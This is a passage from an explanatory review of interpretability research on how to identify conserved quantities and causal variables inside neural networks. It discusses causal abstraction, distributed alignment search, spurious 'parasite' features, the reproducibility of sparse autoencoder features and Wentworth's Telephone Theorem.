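The theorem can also be applied to conserved quantities, though Yao and colleagues do not list them among their settings. Siamese training on trajectory pairs relies on the fact that any two states on one trajectory have the same conserved quantities and usually differ in everything else. If the theorem's conditions hold, an encoder that gives both states the same output and keeps all the shared information identifies the conserved quantities as a block, up to an invertible function.

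For a pendulum that swings back and forth, the block contains one number, so the encoder can return E or exp(E). For a planet's orbit, the block contains all three conserved quantities, and the encoder can return any invertible mixture of them. A Siamese network with a single output cannot keep all of this information, which helps explain why the one trained on orbits learned the angular momentum but not the energy.

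Separating the energy from the other two would require pairs of states that share only the energy. An experimenter could get them by letting a moving body bounce off a fixed obstacle without losing energy, since the bounce changes its angular momentum. Pairing states from before and after many different bounces would give a block that contains only the energy. Recordings of undisturbed orbits would not be enough.

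The condition about other variables leaking in also matters, because in very short recordings even the angle is nearly constant, and an encoder can include it with little penalty. The block also contains anything else that is constant within a recording but differs between recordings. If each video shows a pendulum of a different colour, the block includes colour as well as energy.

Pairing states does not distinguish the pendulum's colour from its energy, although the colour has no effect on the motion and the energy determines how high the pendulum swings. At best, therefore, pairing identifies a variable without establishing its causal role. Finding that role requires repainting or pushing the pendulum and observing what changes.

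### When the law of motion is known

A known law of motion provides a different kind of constraint. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) assumes that a hidden state z changes to m(z) at each time step, and that the researcher knows the function m, called the mechanism. The observations are again x = g(z) with g unknown. The encoder must be invertible, and its outputs must change according to m from one observation to the next.

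An encoder that outputs a relabelled state a(z) passes this test if

a(m(z)) = m(a(z))

Relabelling the state and then moving it forward must give the same result as moving it forward and then relabelling it. Relabellings with this property are called equivariances of m, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that they are the only ones the test cannot exclude. Changing units from metres to inches is a typical example, since many physical laws keep their form under such a change.

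If nothing changes, m(z) = z and every invertible relabelling satisfies the equation. This is true of a conserved quantity considered by itself, so constancy cannot distinguish E from exp(E).

The law for the full state can be more informative. For a harmonic oscillator, doubling the position and velocity gives another valid motion with four times the energy, so a relabelling that doubles both passes the test. A pendulum's period depends on how far it swings, so a continuous relabelling of its swings that respects the law must match each swing with one of the same period, and therefore the same energy. The relabelling can still swap left and right or shift the swing in time. The law thus fixes the pendulum's energy, but anyone who knew the law could already have calculated the energy from it.

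Several known mechanisms together exclude more relabellings than one does, because a relabelling has to be compatible with all of them. Suppose that friction halves a puck's speed z every second. Doubling z is compatible with this mechanism, because halving and doubling z gives the same result in either order. Now suppose that the puck sometimes also gets a push that adds 1 to its speed. Doubling after the push gives 2z + 2, while doubling before it gives 2z + 1, so the push excludes this relabelling.

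Pushes could determine the right function of the energy in the same way. If an experimenter can add any chosen amount to E, the relabelling exp(E) fails, because adding 1 to E multiplies exp(E) by about 2.72 instead of adding 1 to it. The only continuous relabelling left is a constant shift, which is harmless because the zero point of energy is a convention. Changing the energy by known amounts therefore provides information that its constancy cannot.

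The argument requires the researcher to know what the push does. If the researcher knows only a list of possible mechanisms, one of them can imitate another. For example, an encoder that outputs exp(E) fits the data perfectly if the list also includes multiplication by 2.72. Ahuja and colleagues prove that equivariances and such imitations are the only sources of ambiguity. Extending the list with mechanisms that never occur can create more imitations, but observing more mechanisms can remove some, because the same relabelling has to work for all of them.

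Imitations are easy to construct when the list is very flexible, such as all the functions a neural network can represent. A world model like DreamerV3 learns its representation and its update rule together, and both are flexible networks. Accurate predictions alone therefore do not guarantee that the coordinates of its hidden state correspond to the variables in the true law. Ahuja and colleagues do not offer a training method for such cases and leave open how to learn a mechanism and a representation together.

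## Candidate causal variables where no equations are known

Most tasks that language models perform have no known equations. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna", but there is no standard list of the intermediate quantities it should compute. A researcher can still propose an algorithm for the task and test whether the network carries it out.

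### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use causal abstraction theory to test whether an algorithm, given as a few variables and rules for computing them, describes a network. It does if each variable has a counterpart in the activations, and setting the counterpart has the same effect in the network as setting the variable does in the algorithm. They test this with interchange interventions, which swap in values computed from another input, in both the algorithm and the network. The share of swaps after which the two outputs agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

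Their smallest example is a network that answers "true" only if its inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. Suppose the inputs are (0, 1), and we replace the first variable with its value for the inputs (1, 1). The algorithm now has two ones and returns "true". In the network, replacing h₁ with its value for (1, 1), which is 0.60, gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The unit h₁ is therefore not the counterpart of the first variable.

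However, the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network does implement the algorithm, but the algorithm's variables lie along rotated directions instead of in single units.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Run the frozen network on two inputs and multiply both hidden states by a rotation matrix R.
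2. Replace some coordinates of the first state with those of the second, then undo the rotation.
3. Finish the computation and compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeat with other inputs.

This differs from interchange along a probe direction, because the search chooses R to make the swap succeed, not to predict the variable.

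Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. In a network with 16 units per layer, the method's accuracy was 1.00 in the first layer but only 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third, where 0.50 is chance. The best alignment with groups of unrotated units in the first layer reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit R.

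A variable can score perfectly even when its description is wrong. In a second experiment, the language model BERT classified whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, which showed that the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check failed to split the equality variable in the first experiment, which supports that variable's original description.

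*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a larger language model, by also learning how many coordinates each variable needs. In every version, someone has to propose the algorithm first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. They make four further assumptions:

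- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

This result is possible because swapping some coordinates between two inputs usually creates a combination that no single input produces. An unrestricted map can assign this combination to any hidden state, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore act as a lookup table that implements the algorithm in place of the network.

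To test whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a trainable invertible neural network. On the equality task, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, which removed the difference between layers that Geiger and colleagues had found. Accuracy exceeded 80% on a network that still had its random starting weights.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The flexible map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations were nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained.

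These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. A rotation may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but a flexible map may find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results, because their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely, but say they cannot justify this formally.

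### Generalisation as a further test

The flexible maps worked on test sentences not used to fit them. But when Sutter and colleagues fitted the maps with one set of names and tested them with another, accuracy was low. They suggest that generalisation should help distinguish real understanding of a network from memorised patterns.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this into a reply. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if "implement" is defined loosely enough. They accept that a network aligned by a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map does let someone control the output. But they argue that such an alignment explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do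 in new situations. For example, a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also solve it with arrows, if the child can tell up from down.

In this reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a reason to prefer linear maps, citing an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with such maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. This is weak evidence that none exist, because most of the searches they review looked only for linearly stored variables.

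### Spurious variables from nearly linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a swap can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation.

Suppose one activation is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. A second activation is −1 for a singular subject, and the model predicts a plural verb when this activation is positive. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is". Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of "the woman" adds 2 to both activations. The result is (0, 1), so the model predicts "are". This makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although later layers don't use the gender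 activation.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They found this one in the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. They also looked at a plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition, because nobody would propose that English verbs work this way. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81.

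Rotations alone had failed to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When the researchers removed the two directions it had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the carry information to change sums by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

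Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as spurious. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which a swap exploits a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't necessarily a fault, because a real variable may lie partly along such a direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object that the two directions are not causally connected, but they have no general definition of when directions are causally independent.

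### Whether a symmetry would restrict the map enough

An invariance could help rule out some of these maps. In the sentences about Anna and Ben, the algorithm's variable records only the order of the names, so its value should stay the same when other names replace Anna and Ben. The flexible map that failed on new names violated this invariance. Researchers can test for such an invariance without equations, as long as they know which changes to the input should leave the variable the same.

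Requiring an invariance does not restrict a map that has access to every input in advance. A lookup table can give each sentence the value the algorithm assigns it, so it has all the algorithm's symmetries. Requiring a particular shape doesn't help either, because a flexible invertible map can move any twelve distinct points, one for each month, onto a circle in calendar order.

Even a linear map can fit any arrangement if there are few examples. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the vectors for the twelve months will almost certainly be linearly independent, so some linear map sends them to any twelve chosen points, such as a circle in calendar order or one in alphabetical order. A better test would fit the map to eight months and check whether the other four land in the right places, which they should not do for an alphabetical circle. A symmetry that passes this test is informative because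 it predicts data that were not used in the fitting.

The network's computation must also respect the symmetry. Months repeat in a cycle of twelve, but according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A search restricted to the calendar's symmetry might find the circle of months but miss the numbers the model uses to calculate.

Even the right symmetry might not show where the variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions, yet this agreement doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. Researchers can therefore use a symmetry to reject many bad candidates, but they need to combine it with a simple class of maps and tests on new inputs.

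### Features that change with the random seed

Another way to filter candidates is to repeat the search and keep those that recur. The basis for this is what Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the universality hypothesis, the expectation that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits. Bao's separately trained pendulum models fit this expectation, since they led to almost the same conserved quantity.

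For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often hope that these directions, called features, are the variables the model uses.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as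 shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its partner.

Two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two larger autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared just 30%.

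The agreement was higher for smaller dictionaries, for longer training, and for autoencoders that penalise the total size of the feature activations instead of fixing the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and this kind of penalty, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of letters within longer words. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

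All of these comparisons used the same language model, so the differences came from the search and do not show that separately trained language models have different variables.

Later work suggests that the disagreement comes partly from describing the same structure in different ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features often reflected the same low-dimensional subspace in different runs, just as two maps can show the same ground with differently rotated axes. It may therefore be better to compare subspaces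 than individual directions.

The problem of the map also arises when comparing separately trained networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and high-level model can have several valid alignments. For a single numerical candidate, running both networks on the same inputs and comparing the candidate's values directly avoids this problem.

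Even when stability rules out an accident of a particular search, it can't show that a network uses what the search found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the spurious link between gender and verb number in other language models too, as expected, because any competent model distinguishes "man" from "woman" and "is" from "are".

### The Telephone Theorem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a theoretical argument for looking for conserved quantities. In the game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and most of its content is soon lost. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem states that any information that survives an unlimited number of such steps must be carried by something each step preserves exactly.

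Suppose the message includes one yes-or-no answer, and each player passes it on correctly 90% of the time. After 20 players, the answer is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than a guess. But if every player preserves the number of words exactly, the last player still knows how many words the original had.

The proof considers a chain of messages M₀, M₁, M₂, …, in which each message depends only on the one before. Passing a message on cannot add information about M₀, so the amount of information can only fall or stay the same. Since it can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. In that limit, Mₙ₊₁ contains as much information about M₀ as Mₙ does. Someone who hears either message must then draw the same conclusions about M₀, so

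fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

where fₙ(Mₙ) is the probability distribution for M₀ given Mₙ. This equation is the deterministic constraint. It makes f a conserved quantity of the chain, although the way to calculate it can change from step to step.

Wentworth's physical example is a box of gas. Collisions soon destroy any usable information about the positions of individual molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. People also use these variables to describe a gas. Wentworth proposes that most human abstractions similarly summarise the information that remains relevant far away. If so, a network that has to make long-range predictions would benefit from representing conserved quantities.

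The theorem is much weaker than this proposal. It covers only the limit of infinitely many steps and gives no rate at which a chain approaches that limit, so a quantity that survives for 1,000 steps may still be slowly disappearing. The constraint also may not be visible in any single part of the message. For example, if each player makes two slightly inaccurate copies of a piece of string, no single copy preserves the length, but the average length converges as the number of copies grows. A network could likewise preserve a quantity across many activations even if none of them is constant.

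A chain of states that loses no information gives no way to single out a conserved quantity. For an ideal pendulum, one can calculate the starting state exactly from any later state, so information about the starting angle and velocity is preserved along with the energy. The energy can be singled out only if something destroys the other information, such as small random errors in the timing of each swing.

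Transformers fit the theorem poorly because attention gives the model direct access to earlier positions, so information doesn't have to pass from word to word. Treating all the stored activations as one message restores the chain, but the chain isn't lossy because that message contains everything the model has read. The layers don't form a lossy chain either if, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues assume, different inputs always produce different hidden states. The theorem suits a recurrent world model better because the model's next hidden state depends on the previous one when it predicts without new observations.

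The theorem also gives no procedure for finding f in a network. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, says the Telephone Theorem had been the main foundation of this line of work for about a year and a half, and proposes a different foundation.

One could try applying Bao's variance ratio to a language model to find combinations of activations that stay constant within a document but differ between documents. The search would probably return the document's language, topic or formatting, whether or not they affect the model's next word. It would also miss any variable that changes from sentence to sentence.

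### Searching without a proposed algorithm

None of the methods described so far has been used to search a language model for invariants without labels, although such work may exist. The closest work is *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026), which tries to learn the high-level algorithm itself from measurements of a system. This would be useful for a network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, because nobody knows which algorithm to propose.

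Saulus and colleagues' method assumes that many low-level variables influence one another through a few hidden factors. If each of ten units affects each of ten others directly, there are 100 connections. If all the influence passes through one factor, 20 connections are enough, ten into the factor and ten out. Saulus and colleagues prove that when a system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it, so interventions on the units have matching effects on the factors.

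To make the factors identifiable, they also assume that each one has "anchors", low-level variables that influence only that factor or are influenced only by it. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables are anchors. Under this and related assumptions, the method recovers the factors up to simple relabelling.

It is unclear how well these assumptions fit a language model, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things and may not be an anchor for any of them. Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known factors and on a neural network that does arithmetic. They had no known abstraction to compare with for the arithmetic network, so they judged that result qualitatively.
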